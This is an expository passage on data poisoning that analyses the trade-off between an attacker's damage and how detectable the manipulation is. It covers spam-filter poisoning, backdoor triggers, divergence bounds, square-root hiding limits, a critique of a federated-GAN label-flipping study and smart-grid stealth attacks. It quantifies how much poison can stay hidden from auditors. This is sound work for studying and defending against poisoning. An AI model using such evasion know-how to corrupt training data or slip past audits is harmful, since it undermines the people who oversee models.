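# Impact and visibility in the manipulation of training data: how much damage an attacker can do before the change in distribution shows

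## The attacker, the learner and the auditor

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of the data from which a machine-learning model learns. The attacker wants the trained model to fail, either generally or in a chosen case, and wants nobody to notice the alteration before it does. These goals usually conflict. Training examples that look nothing like the normal data can change a model a lot, but a simple outlier check will find them, while examples that blend in tend to change it very little. *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Frederickson, Moore and colleagues, 2018) builds this trade-off into the attacker's objective.

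The attacker alters some of the training data. The learner, a person or organisation with a training algorithm, fits a model to the data it receives. The auditor inspects the data or the trained model for signs of tampering, and is often the same organisation as the learner. Impact is the loss the manipulation causes the learner. Visibility is how well an auditor with specified data, tests and prior knowledge can tell manipulated from clean data.

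### A spam filter that strangers can write to

SpamBayes is an email filter that scores each word by how often it appeared in past spam and in past legitimate mail, then combines the scores of the words in a new message. An organisation that uses it might retrain it every week on everything its staff received. Anyone who can email the staff can therefore add to the training data.

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) measured how much damage an attacker can do by sending messages that a spam filter later trains on. The attacker worked under two restrictions: he could write the body of a message but not its headers, and the learner always labelled his messages as spam. He filled them with ordinary words, which the retrained filter then treated as signs of spam. When he controlled 1% of a 10,000-message training set, the filter misclassified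 36% of legitimate mail, enough that most users would be better off switching it off.

Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, counted at least four large-scale attempts by spammers to skew Gmail's filter between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. The spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", corrupting the labels without changing the messages.

Attackers differ in how they can influence the training data. Some add whole examples, as in the SpamBayes experiment. Others change the labels or the content (the features) of existing examples, or influence which examples enter the training set. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) uses "clean-label" for attackers who cannot control the labels. In malware detection, for example, anyone can submit a file, but antivirus software decides its label. Deletion gets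 the least attention. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) examined 65 papers and found that almost all covered attacks that insert or substitute text, so there is little evidence on what an attacker could do by deletion alone.

Attackers also have different goals. An indiscriminate attack degrades the model on nearly everything, as the 36% figure shows. A targeted attack changes the outcome on a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest unaffected. Nelson and colleagues gave the example of a contractor who wants a rival's bid to land in the client's spam folder. Their simulated attacker guessed only 30% of the words in each message he wanted to block, yet 300 attack messages changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. They tried only 20 targets, so the percentage is rough.

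A backdoor attack plants a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs carrying a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The best-known early demonstration, from 2017, used a small patch added to images. The classifier worked normally on images without the patch and gave the attacker's label on images with it. NIST points out that such an attack requires some control over the inputs at deployment as well as over the training data, because someone has to add the trigger to those inputs.

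### The contamination model

Write P for the clean distribution, the one the training data would have had without interference, and Q for the manipulated distribution that the learner receives. The standard way to connect them goes back to the statistician Peter Huber in 1964:

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

Here ε is the poison fraction, the share of the training data that the attacker controls, and R is the distribution of the attacker's points. R can be any distribution. In the SpamBayes experiment, ε was about 0.01 and the attacker's points were emails stuffed with many different words.

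Huber's attacker can add points but cannot choose clean ones to remove. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, contrasts this attacker with a stronger one who inspects the sample and then replaces any fraction ε of it. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) places a third attacker between these two. This attacker can remove probability mass from the underlying distribution as well as add it, shifting the distribution by up to ε in total variation (defined below). A result proved for one of these attackers need not hold for another, even at the same ε.

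Under any of them, collecting more data does not dilute the harm if the poison fraction stays constant, because the amount of poison grows with the dataset. No estimator is then guaranteed to converge on the truth, as *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes of Huber's version.

### The auditor's test

More data helps the auditor. In the simplest version of the problem, the auditor has n independent samples and must decide whether they came from P or from Q. The auditor can raise a false alarm (type-I error) by calling clean data manipulated, or miss a detection (type-II error) by passing manipulated data as clean.

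When the auditor knows both distributions, the best test is the likelihood-ratio test. The auditor divides each sample's probability under Q by its probability under P, multiplies the ratios together, and raises the alarm when the product passes a threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) studies the smallest number of samples at which some test meets stated limits on both errors. This number, the detection sample size, is probably the most practical single measure of visibility, because an auditor can use it to plan how many samples to collect.

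An exact formula fixes what any test can achieve. The smallest possible sum of the false-alarm rate and the missed-detection rate is

1 − TV(Pⁿ, Qⁿ)

where Pⁿ and Qⁿ are the distributions of the whole n-sample dataset and TV is the total variation distance. A sum of 1 is what an auditor gets by ignoring the data. A sum of 0 means certainty.

Real auditors do worse than the formula, since they rarely know Q and often know P only roughly. The formula therefore guarantees the attacker that if 1 − TV(Pⁿ, Qⁿ) is close to 1, no test can reliably catch him from those n samples.

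### Five distances

Total variation is one of several measures of how far Q lies from P, and the choice matters because the same manipulation can look large on one scale and tiny on another. Suppose the attacker controls 2% of messages and puts a certain word in every one of them. If half of clean messages already contain that word, its frequency rises from 50% to 51%. If only 1% of clean messages contain it, its frequency rises from 1% to 2.98%.

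**Total variation distance** is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. Under the contamination model it is at most ε, and for the common word it is 0.01.

**KL divergence**, KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[log(Q/P)], is the average log-likelihood ratio per sample when the data come from Q. It measures how fast evidence for Q over P accumulates. For the common word it is about 0.0002 in natural-log units.

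**Chi-squared divergence** is the mean squared relative difference between the two densities, χ²(Q‖P) = E_P[(Q/P − 1)²]. For the common word it is 0.0004. The KL divergence is half of that, as expected for a small change. Both quantities scale with the square of the change, so a manipulation half as large takes about four times as many samples to detect.

| | Common word (50% to 51%) | Rare word (1% to 2.98%) |
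|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.01 | 0.0198 |
| KL divergence | 0.0002 | 0.0129 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.0004 | 0.0396 |
| Messages until the average log-likelihood ratio reaches 3 (odds of about 20 to 1) | about 15,000 | about 230 |

The poison fraction is 2% in both columns. Total variation merely doubles, while the evidence per message grows about 65-fold, because tripling the frequency of a rare word is far more surprising than nudging a common one. (The rare word also breaks the half-of-chi-squared rule, since its change is not small relative to where it started.)

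By the formula for the error rates, an auditor who watches only the common word also makes slow progress. The lowest sum of the two error rates this auditor can reach is 0.99 with one message, about 0.92 with 100, about 0.32 with 10,000 and about 0.05 with 40,000.

None of these three distances takes account of how far apart two values are. The remaining two do.

**Wasserstein distance** is the least work needed to reshape distribution P into Q, as if they were piles of earth, where work is the amount moved times the distance it travels. Suppose every clean message is exactly 200 words long. If the attacker makes 2% of them 201 words long, the distance is 0.02 words. If he makes the same 2% run to 100,000 words, it is about 2,000. Total variation is 0.02 in both cases. If he instead lengthens every message by one word, total variation rises to its maximum of 1, but the Wasserstein distance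 is only 1 word. Wasserstein distance is therefore the natural measure for an attacker who can change everything slightly, whom the contamination model describes badly. For attacks on the inputs of a classifier, Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, proved that a cap on how far each point may move yields the same worst-case loss as a cap on a version of the Wasserstein distance that uses the longest move instead of the average one.

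**Maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD) uses a kernel, a function that scores the similarity between two points. The squared MMD is the average similarity within P, plus the average similarity within Q, minus twice the average similarity across the two. With a bell-shaped kernel 100 words wide, lengthening 2% of messages from 200 to 201 words gives an MMD of 0.0002. Lengthening them to 1,000 words gives 0.028, and so does lengthening them to 100,000, because both lengths have a similarity of almost zero to normal mail. The auditor's choice of kernel therefore determines which differences show up in the MMD.

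In the message-length example, if clean mail never runs to 201 words, KL(Q‖P) is infinite, and a single message of that length proves that the data were manipulated. With a 2% poison fraction, the chance that an auditor sees no such message in 150 is about 5%. Pensia and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that the number of samples needed depends on whether manipulated or clean datasets are the rare ones. When datasets are rarely manipulated, doing usefully better than always answering "clean" takes on the order of 1/ε samples, no matter how rare manipulation is. When most datasets are manipulated, establishing that one is clean takes more samples, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of how rare clean datasets are.

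### Measuring the damage

The simplest measure of impact is excess test error, which is how much higher the error on clean test data is for a model trained on Q than for one trained on P. This measure suits indiscriminate attacks.

Statisticians more often work with parameter shift, the distance between an estimate and the true value. How far an attacker can shift an estimate depends heavily on the learner's choice of estimator, so a figure for the damage from 1% poisoning is meaningless unless it names the estimator. Kamath gives the textbook contrast between the average and the median for data from a bell curve with known spread. One corrupted point can move the average as far as the attacker likes. For example, raising one of 1,000 values by a million raises the average by 1,000. The median stays within an error of order 1/√n + ε even when the attacker reads the data first, and no estimator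 improves on that rate.

Targeted and backdoor attacks are usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of triggered or targeted inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Fendley and colleagues express it as the average of a success score between 0 and 1 over the poisoned test inputs, and what counts as success varies. In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer counts. A model that already errs on 5% of those inputs before the attack therefore starts with a 5% "success rate", and readers need that baseline to interpret the result. For text generators, the score may measure degree, such as how toxic an output is.

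Papers usually report attack success alongside clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on untouched test inputs. In an indiscriminate attack, a drop in clean accuracy is the damage the attacker wants, and two points would be a feeble result. In a backdoor attack, the drop is a side effect that might give the attacker away, so he wants it as close to zero as possible, and the same two points would be a serious risk.

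### Visible to whom

How visible a manipulation is depends on how an auditor looks for it. The literature is unclear on this point. Fendley and colleagues found that researchers use "stealthiness" to describe poisons that are hard to detect, small poison fractions, unchanged performance on clean data and correct-looking labels. An attack can have one of these four properties without the others.

Whether an auditor notices an attack depends first on what the auditor measures. In the SpamBayes experiment, 204 attack messages made up 2% of the training set by number, but they held between six and seven times as many words as the entire original dataset. The attack would be obvious from file sizes but almost invisible in a count of messages. More generally, by the data-processing inequality, summarizing data can shrink the total variation, KL and chi-squared distances between P and Q but can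 never enlarge them, so any statistic chosen for convenience may discard the evidence of an attack.

An auditor can also measure a message's harm directly instead of examining how the data looks. Nelson and colleagues trained small filters on 20 messages, with and without the suspect message, and compared their mistakes on 50 others. Each broad-attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages correctly delivered by an average of at least 6.8, while none of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between the two caught every attack message with no false alarms. But the audit could not distinguish targeted-attack messages from ordinary spam, because their effect would appear only when the rival's bid arrived, and the 50 test messages included no such email. This was a small preliminary trial against a very blunt attack, so the perfect score is little evidence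 that the audit would catch subtler ones. Its failure on the targeted attack is more likely to hold generally, because it follows from how the audit works. NIST similarly says of the field as a whole that ordinary performance metrics usually expose indiscriminate attacks, while targeted ones are "notoriously challenging to defend against".

Finally, the auditor needs a clean baseline. Bursztein recommends running each new classifier beside the previous one on the same traffic, and keeping a curated "golden" dataset that every new version must classify correctly before launch. Both are imperfect substitutes for knowing P. If the attacker works slowly, the previous classifier may already be poisoned, and a golden dataset protects only the kinds of message somebody thought to include. The trusted sample must also be large enough to detect the change. In the earlier example, a common word rises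 from 50% to 51%. An auditor who estimates its normal frequency from 1,000 trusted messages will have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which is larger than the change itself, and collecting more suspect mail won't reduce that error.

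## Why damage grows faster than the evidence of it

An attacker who halves a small manipulation makes it about four times as hard to detect, but usually only halves the damage. This follows from a little algebra that applies to anything a learner averages.

### The Cauchy–Schwarz bound

Let h be a quantity that the learner averages over the training data, such as the frequency of a word or the brightness of a pixel. The damage is the distance its average moves, E_Q h − E_P h. With p and q for the densities of P and Q, that distance equals

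E_P[(h − E_P h)(q/p − 1)]

This is the average of a product. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that such an average cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two factors' mean squares. The mean square of the first factor is the variance of h, and that of the second is the chi-squared divergence, so

|E_Q h − E_P h| ≤ √(Var_P(h) · χ²(Q‖P))

Statisticians call this the Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins bound, and *A New Lower Bound for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Based on Hammersley-Chapman-Robbins Bound* (2019) includes a one-line proof. The bound holds however the attacker produced Q. No bound of this kind can be tighter, because the chi-squared divergence is the largest squared shift in the mean, relative to the variance, over all choices of h, as *A Bilateral Bound on the Mean-Square Error for Estimation in Model Mismatch* (2023) notes. The shift reaches this maximum when h is the density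 ratio q/p.

Now take the contamination model, Q = (1 − ε)P + εR. The damage is ε(E_R h − E_P h), which is linear in the poison fraction. The chi-squared divergence is ε²χ²(R‖P), because q − p equals ε(r − p) and the divergence squares it. Both statements are exact. *On f-Divergences* (2018) proves the second as a lemma and extends it to the KL divergence and its smooth relatives, which are all quadratic when ε is small:

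KL(Q‖P) ≈ ½ε²χ²(R‖P)

The factor of one half comes from a formula in *On Relations Between the Relative entropy and χ²-Divergence, Generalizations and Applications* (2020). The formula follows the path of mixtures from one distribution to the other, where λ is the fraction of the way along. It gives the KL divergence as the integral, from λ = 0 to 1, of the chi-squared divergence at each point divided by λ. For a small change, the chi-squared divergence grows as λ², so the integrand grows as λ, and the integral of λ from 0 to 1 is one half.

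Intuitively, poison makes some values more common and others rarer. An auditor counts the more common values as evidence of tampering and the rarer ones as evidence against it, and to first order the two cancel. Some evidence remains because the suspicious values appear slightly more often than they would in clean data. Each of those values is only weak evidence, and the excess is small too, so the remaining evidence is the product of two small quantities.

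### One per cent of poison in a bell curve

Suppose clean values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the attacker's values follow the same curve centred on 1. With ε = 0.01, the mean of the data rises by 0.01. Since χ²(R‖P) is e − 1, or about 1.72, χ²(Q‖P) is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. The Cauchy–Schwarz ceiling on the shift from any manipulation with this divergence is therefore about 0.013, and the attacker achieves about three quarters of it.

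The KL divergence is about 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ per sample, so n·KL reaches 1 after about 11,600 samples. (The theorem behind the approximation requires a bounded ratio r/p, which two bell curves don't have. For the KL divergence a finite χ²(R‖P) is enough, and the error here is about 3%.)

| Poison fraction | Shift in the mean | χ²(Q‖P) | Samples until n·KL = 1 | Samples for 5% false alarms and 5% misses |
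|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.00004 | about 46,600 | about 252,000 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.00017 | about 11,600 | about 63,000 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.00069 | about 2,900 | about 15,700 |

Doubling the poison fraction doubles the damage and cuts the number of samples needed to detect it to a quarter. The last column matters more to an auditor because n·KL = 1 is a weak standard of evidence, at which even the best test has false-alarm and miss rates that sum to about 0.48.

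All these figures are for an auditor who knows both P and R. An auditor who knows only P and compares the sample mean with zero needs about 108,000 samples, rather than 63,000, to keep both error rates to 5% when 1% of the data is poison. Comparing only the mean discards some of the evidence, because the poison also slightly changes the curve's shape.

### The worst manipulation at a given distance

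In that example the attacker's distribution was fixed in advance. A cleverer attacker would choose Q to do the most damage at a given level of visibility. Finding that Q is a central problem of distributionally robust optimisation, the study of decisions that perform well even under the worst distribution in a specified set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys the field.

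Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, solved it for small KL divergences. Among all distributions Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ η, the largest possible average of h is

E_P h + √(2η Var_P(h)) + (κ₃/3Var_P(h))·η + …

where κ₃ is the third central moment of h, a measure of how lopsided its distribution is. The damage thus grows with the square root of the divergence. To get there, Lam shows that the worst Q multiplies the clean density by e^(βh), rescaled so that it sums to 1. Values with a high h become more common and values with a low h become rarer, and β sets how strongly. For small β the average of h moves by β·Var_P(h), while the divergence is only ½β²·Var_P(h). Eliminating β gives the square root.

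For the bell curve, this worst case is moving every point slightly to the right. With the same divergence as the 1% attack, it shifts the mean by 0.013 instead of 0.01. An attacker who adds only 1% of the points can't quite do this, because it would require thinning the left tail by more than 1%.

As another example, suppose h is 1 when a fixed classifier gets an example wrong and 0 otherwise, and the clean error rate is 5%. A manipulation with a KL divergence of 0.0001, for which n·KL reaches 1 at 10,000 examples, can raise the measured error rate to at most 5.31%. At this scale, the square-root term accounts for nearly all of the increase, and the third term contributes only 0.003 percentage points.

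Lam also covers quantities that depend on several independent draws. The formula keeps its form, but h is replaced by a function that sums each draw's average effect on the result. Up to a constant, this is what statisticians call the influence function. The square root therefore applies to more than averages, but only when the quantity responds smoothly to small changes in the distribution.

It also depends on the choice of distance. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2020), in *Worst-Case Sensitivity*, worked out the worst-case growth for several of them:

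| Distance from P | Growth of the worst-case damage | What sets the rate |
|---|---|---|
| KL, chi-squared and other smooth divergences | square root of the distance | standard deviation of h |
| Total variation | linear | gap between the highest and lowest values of h |
| Wasserstein | linear | steepest slope of h |

Their explanation is that if a small step δ away from P produces a distance of δ^k, the damage grows as the distance to the power 1/k. Damage therefore grows faster than visibility when visibility is measured by KL or chi-squared, where k is 2, but not when it is measured by total variation or Wasserstein, where k is 1. The difference matters in practice because KL and chi-squared determine how many samples an auditor needs.

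### How much damage stays hidden

To turn a divergence into a guarantee about tests, one more step is needed. KL divergences of independent samples add up, so a dataset of n samples has divergence n·KL. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation distance between whole datasets:

TV(Pⁿ, Qⁿ) ≤ √(n·KL/2)

Since the two error rates of the best test sum to 1 − TV, a small n·KL means that every test is nearly useless. The inequality becomes empty once n·KL passes 2. For large divergences *On f-Divergences* recommends the Bretagnole–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−n·KL)), which is the tighter of the two above 1.594. (The KL divergence also fixes how fast the miss rate falls as samples accumulate, by the Chernoff–Stein lemma.)

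Suppose the attacker insists that no test should get the sum of its error rates below 0.9. By Pinsker's inequality he is safe if KL is at most 0.02/n. Putting that into Lam's formula gives a worst-case damage of 0.2σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of h. In the bell-curve example, he can afford a poison fraction of about 0.15/√n:

| Training samples | Poisons he can hide | Poison fraction | Shift in the mean |
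|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 15 | 0.15% | 0.0015 |
| 1,000,000 | about 150 | 0.015% | 0.00015 |

As the size n of the dataset grows, the number of poisoned examples an attacker can hide grows as √n, but the total damage they do shrinks as 1/√n.

The standard error of an average is σ/√n, so hidden damage of 0.2σ/√n is a fifth of the learner's ordinary sampling error. (For a shifted bell curve the exact limit is a quarter, because Pinsker's inequality gives a slightly low figure.) *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong, 2016) reaches the same σ/√n scale by a different method. It shows that reweighting the observed sample within a divergence of ρ/n can move the average of a quantity h by up to about √(ρ·Var(h)/n) in either direction, with the divergence scaled so that it is twice the KL divergence for small changes. At ρ = 3.84 the range is the ordinary 95% confidence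 interval.

This is reassuring for anyone who only wants an average. An auditor who knows the clean value of that average can catch an attacker who shifts it by several standard errors just by checking it. Serious harm can therefore go unnoticed only if the auditor doesn't know the clean value or checks the wrong average, or if the attacker targets something other than an average.

### The square-root law of covert communication

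Radio engineers found the same square-root scaling while studying how to send messages that nobody notices. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) considers a sender, Alice, who transmits to Bob over a noisy channel while a warden, Willie, tries to tell whether she is transmitting. In n uses of the channel, she can send on the order of √n bits while keeping the sum of Willie's error rates above 1 − ε, where ε is now any small number she chooses. If she sends more than that order, either Willie detects her almost surely or Bob can't decode the message reliably. Willie needs only a device that measures average signal power to detect her.

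The proof follows the steps above. Alice keeps her signal power at about 1/√n. The zeroth-order and first-order terms of the KL divergence vanish, leaving a term proportional to the square of the power, so n·KL stays bounded. A similar law holds in steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent files, where a sender can safely alter about √n of a file's n symbols. Bash and colleagues trace this law to the same quadratic behaviour, and it is the closest match to the number of poisoned examples an attacker can hide.

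But the parallel with poisoning is incomplete. The total number of bits Alice can send grows with n, even though the number per use falls towards zero. A poisoner's effect depends on his share of the data, so a larger n is worse for him. Alice also shares a secret with Bob, usually a random codebook that Willie has never seen, whereas the attacker shares no secret with the learner. If Willie knew the codebook, he could detect the message by decoding it as Bob does.

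*Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) shows that on some channels a mixture of active signals looks exactly like silence. Alice can then send a message whose length grows in proportion to n at zero divergence, because the sequence of signals carries the message and Willie sees only the usual mixture. Damage to averages has no counterpart to this case, since by the Cauchy–Schwarz bound a poisoner who reproduces P exactly does no damage to any average.

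In radio, as in data auditing, what the warden knows affects how much can be hidden. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the warden, Willie, has all the information he could physically obtain about the public signals around Alice's and subtracts his best estimate of them. The square-root law still holds, but the size of Alice's hidden message is proportional to the variance of the noise left after subtraction. By analogy, an auditor who can explain more of the ordinary variation in the data (by day of the week, say, or by source) leaves an attacker less noise to hide poison in. Ahmadi and colleagues exclude lasting uncertainty about the noise level, and cite earlier work in which such uncertainty, caused by jamming for example, lets Alice send at a rate that does not fall to zero.

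### A learner who does not know the clean distribution

So far the auditor has known P exactly. A learner who knew P exactly would have no need to learn from the data.

Statisticians often handle this ignorance with Le Cam's method, which considers two candidates for the truth, P₁ and P₂, whose parameters lie a distance d apart. Any estimate is at least d/2 away from one of the two parameters. If the learner can barely tell from the samples which candidate is true, he must sometimes guess wrong. In the worse of the two cases, his expected error is at least d/4 times the overlap between the two sample distributions, which is 1 − TV.

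*A Le Cam Type Bound for Adversarial Learning and Applications* (Xu, Bello and Honorio, 2020) extends Le Cam's method to a learner who sees manipulated data. The bound now depends on the overlap between the manipulated distributions Q₁ and Q₂, which the attacker can try to maximize.

Suppose the clean data follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and a mean of either 0 or 0.05, and the attacker can shift the distribution by 0.01 in total variation. The two candidate distributions are 0.02 apart in total variation, so the attacker can turn either into an equal mixture of the two. The learner then receives identical data in both cases, so the learner's expected error in the worse case is at least 0.0125 for any sample size n, rather than shrinking as 1/√n. With enough data, an auditor might notice that the mixture matches neither candidate, but still couldn't tell which mean was true.

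Xu and colleagues also give a version that adds a term δ for the attacker to the classical bound. For the mean of bell-curve data in one dimension, the lower limit on the error is

(σ/8√n)(1/√e + 2δ)

This version is less informative than it looks because they prove only that δ lies between zero and a sum of total variation distances. If δ is zero, the attacker adds nothing to the bound. They also remark that δ is at most twice the attacker's budget per sample, but this overlooks that total variation grows with n. Their calculation for added Gaussian noise does account for that growth. Limiting the shift to 2tσ/√n is enough to keep the total variation between n-sample datasets below t. For t = 0.1, this limit is the 0.2σ/√n found above.

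### Label flipping in federated image generators

*Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (Shah and Ghosh, August 2026) is the most direct attempt to test the linear and quadratic laws on trained models. It studies image generators that produce a picture of whatever class the user requests. Shah and Ghosh trained these generators by federated learning, in which many clients train on their own private data and a server averages their models. Some clients mislabel images of a source class as a target class, so a request for a "2" may yield something like a "3".

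Shah and Ghosh treat the poisoned target class as a mixture, (1 − β)P_t + βP_s, where P_t is the clean target class, P_s is the source class and β is the effective share of mislabelled images. They measure damage by how close the poisoned target class comes to the source class, and visibility by its divergence from the clean target class. Their two lemmas are the laws derived above in this setting:

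- The divergence from the source class falls by βχ²(P_s‖P_t), to first order.
- The divergence from the clean target class is ½β²χ²(P_s‖P_t), to second order.

The algebra is sound if the classes share a support and have bounded density ratios. Their experiments used 50 clients and three image collections: FEMNIST (handwritten characters), MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They estimated the divergences from nearest-neighbour distances between edge features of the images. They report that damage grew roughly linearly and visibility roughly quadratically on all three collections.

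The numbers don't bear this out very well. These are their results for simple label flipping, with divergence from the source class first and divergence from the clean target class second:

| β | FEMNIST | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 221.0 / 0.4 | 118.4 / 0.2 | 305.3 / 0.5 |
| 0.091 | 222.9 / 39.9 | 119.1 / 18.4 | 307.9 / 54.3 |
| 0.231 | 192.9 / 30.9 | 105.6 / 15.1 | 268.5 / 43.6 |
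| 0.333 | 155.7 / 39.9 | 88.9 / 20.2 | 218.9 / 55.8 |
| 0.5 | 141.7 / 82.1 | 79.2 / 41.3 | 198.3 / 114.6 |

The theory is about small β, but the results there go against it. At β = 0.091 on FEMNIST, the divergence from the clean class is about 100 times its starting value, while the damage measure hasn't moved in the attacker's favour. The visible change is larger at β = 0.091 than at 0.231 on all three datasets. A quadratic curve through the FEMNIST value at β = 0.5 would give about 2.7 at 0.091, but the measured value is 39.9.

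A deeper problem is that the measured divergences are too large for the mixture model. In that model, the divergence of the clean target class from the poisoned one can't exceed −ln(1 − β), which is 0.095 at β = 0.091, and the divergence of the source class can't exceed −ln β, or 2.4. The measured values are hundreds of times larger for the first and about 90 times larger for the second. Either the generators didn't learn the mixture or the estimator doesn't return KL divergences on these features. Even if the estimates were correct, the small-β formulas would apply only to extremely small β. *On f-Divergences* gives the inequality KL ≤ ln(1 + χ²), so a clean divergence of 221 would imply a chi-squared divergence of at least 10⁹⁵.

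Agreement among the datasets is weaker evidence than it seems. Under simple flipping, every CIFAR-10 figure is between 1.36 and 1.43 times the corresponding FEMNIST figure, and the two sets of figures share the same irregular rises and falls. Experiments on unrelated images would not normally share their noise, so the two results don't look like independent confirmations.

A second variant of the attack gives the mislabelled images extra weight in training. Shah and Ghosh predict that only β matters, and report that the two variants gave similar divergences at the same β. But at β = 0.5, the visible divergence on FEMNIST was 38.4 with extra weight and 82.1 without, and the gap was also about twofold on the other two datasets.

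Their results on image quality are more useful to an auditor. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard score that compares the features of generated and real images, where lower is better. Under the strongest weighted attack on FEMNIST, the score for the target class rose from 31.7 to 89.4, but the score over all classes rose only from 28.4 to 30.1 because averaging over 62 classes hid the change.

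They describe the rise in the target-class score as roughly quadratic, but it is close to linear up to β = 0.667, with increases of 15.5, 24.4 and 33.1 at β of 0.333, 0.5 and 0.667. They doubt that an auditor could use this rise to detect the attack, because he doesn't know which pair of classes the attacker chose and would have to watch every pair. But he can compute the target-class score without knowing the source class, so he needs only one check per class. The real obstacle is that each check requires clean images of that class, which the server in federated learning may not have.

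Shah and Ghosh also suggest that an attacker can weaken the evidence while preserving the damage by drawing mislabelled images from several source classes. Their formulas don't support the claim that the damage is preserved. If two source classes barely overlap and are equally distinct from the target, using both instead of one roughly halves the divergence from the clean class, but it also roughly halves the first-order movement towards either source.

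### Where the scaling breaks down

The quadratic law doesn't cover poison outside the support of P, meaning values that clean data never take, like the 201-word messages in the earlier example. An auditor who can recognise such values needs only about 300 samples for a 95% chance of catching poison that makes up 1% of the data, compared with tens of thousands for the bell curve. Wang and colleagues rule out the equivalent signals for Alice because any use of them makes the divergence infinite.

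Values that are merely very rare are almost as bad for the attacker. If he centres his 1% of points on 5 instead of 1, he does five times the damage, but the KL divergence per sample rises roughly 800-fold, to about 0.07. Doubling ε then multiplies the divergence by only 2.2, because most of the evidence comes from points that are suspicious on their own. Choosing between a few strong poisons and many weak ones therefore changes how the divergence scales with ε, as well as the total damage and divergence.

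Lam's formula fails in the attacker's favour when h has heavy tails under P. The formula requires extreme values of h to be exponentially rare, and extreme file sizes and incomes often aren't. The worst-case average over a KL ball can then be infinite however small the ball, because the attacker can place a little probability on enormous values that clean data occasionally contain. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound still holds if the variance is finite, but it limits damage in terms of the chi-squared divergence, which can be large even when the KL divergence is small.

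**Some damage depends on a threshold rather than a smooth average.** A spam filter either delivers a rival's bid or blocks it. A tiny shift in the word counts is enough to block the bid and lose the rival the contract if the bid's score is just below the spam threshold, but has no effect if the score is far below it.

Backdoors are another exception to the law, because the attacker cares only about inputs that carry the trigger. Suppose the trigger appears in 0.01% of clean examples and the attacker adds 0.1% of poisoned ones that all carry it. About 91% of the examples with the trigger are then poisoned, so the attacker almost entirely controls the learner's average over those examples, and adding more poison can hardly increase the damage. An auditor who knew the trigger could count how often it appears, and n·KL would reach 1 after about 600 samples. The secrecy of the trigger protects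 this attack, much as the codebook protects Alice.

If the auditor compares the data with an outdated baseline P₀ instead of P, χ²(Q‖P₀) is above zero even without an attack. *On f-Divergences* shows that it then generally changes linearly with ε. The change can go in either direction, so an attack can make the data look cleaner to the auditor. For example, suppose the baseline has mean 0 and clean data have drifted to a mean of −0.05. An attacker who adds 1% of points centred on 1 moves the mean back to about −0.04, and the divergence from the baseline falls from 0.0025 to 0.0017.

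## Exact trade-offs for estimators and control systems

For some estimators, engineers have worked out the whole trade-off between damage and visibility instead of just bounding it. The best-studied case is an electricity grid. The operator can't directly observe the voltage angles across the network, which make up the grid's "state", and so has to estimate them from noisy sensor readings. The readings correspond to the training data, the estimator corresponds to the learner, and the operator is also the auditor. Unlike in the contamination model, the attacker can disturb every reading a little.

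### The Chernoff–Stein lemma

If the auditor's test must catch at least 95% of attacks, then by the Chernoff–Stein lemma the lowest achievable false-alarm rate shrinks roughly as e^(−n·KL(Q‖P)), where n is the number of independent readings. The exponent is the same if the test must catch 50% or 99% of attacks.

KL(Q‖P) is the average log-likelihood ratio per reading when the data are manipulated. Over a large number n of readings, the total is usually close to n·KL, so an auditor can set the alarm threshold just below that and still catch nearly every attack. Clean data rarely reach this threshold, because a dataset with a likelihood ratio of e^(n·KL) is that many times less probable under the clean distribution P than under the manipulated distribution Q, so all such datasets together have a probability of at most e^(−n·KL) under P. No test that catches nearly every attack has a better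 false-alarm exponent, because almost all manipulated datasets have ratios near this value, and the test must also raise the alarm when clean data look the same.

If the auditor instead fixes the false-alarm rate, the miss rate shrinks at the rate KL(P‖Q) rather than KL(Q‖P). The two divergences are nearly equal for weak attacks.

Because of the lemma, KL divergence measures stealth whichever test the operator uses. When the divergence is low, even the best test is slow to detect the attack. But the lemma describes very large samples, and in practice the number of readings needed can be well above an estimate from the exponent.

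### Hiding the state of a power grid

Sun, Esnaola and colleagues (2017), in *Information-Theoretic Attacks in the Smart Grid*, gave the attacker two aims: to make the readings less informative about the state, and to keep their distribution close to normal. Sun, Esnaola and colleagues (2018), in *Stealth Attacks on the Smart Grid*, added a weight λ between the two. The attacker minimises

I(X; Y_A) + λ·KL(Y_A‖Y)

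where X is the state, Y the clean readings and Y_A the attacked ones. I is the mutual information, which measures how much the readings reveal about the state and is zero when they reveal nothing. A larger λ means a more cautious attacker.

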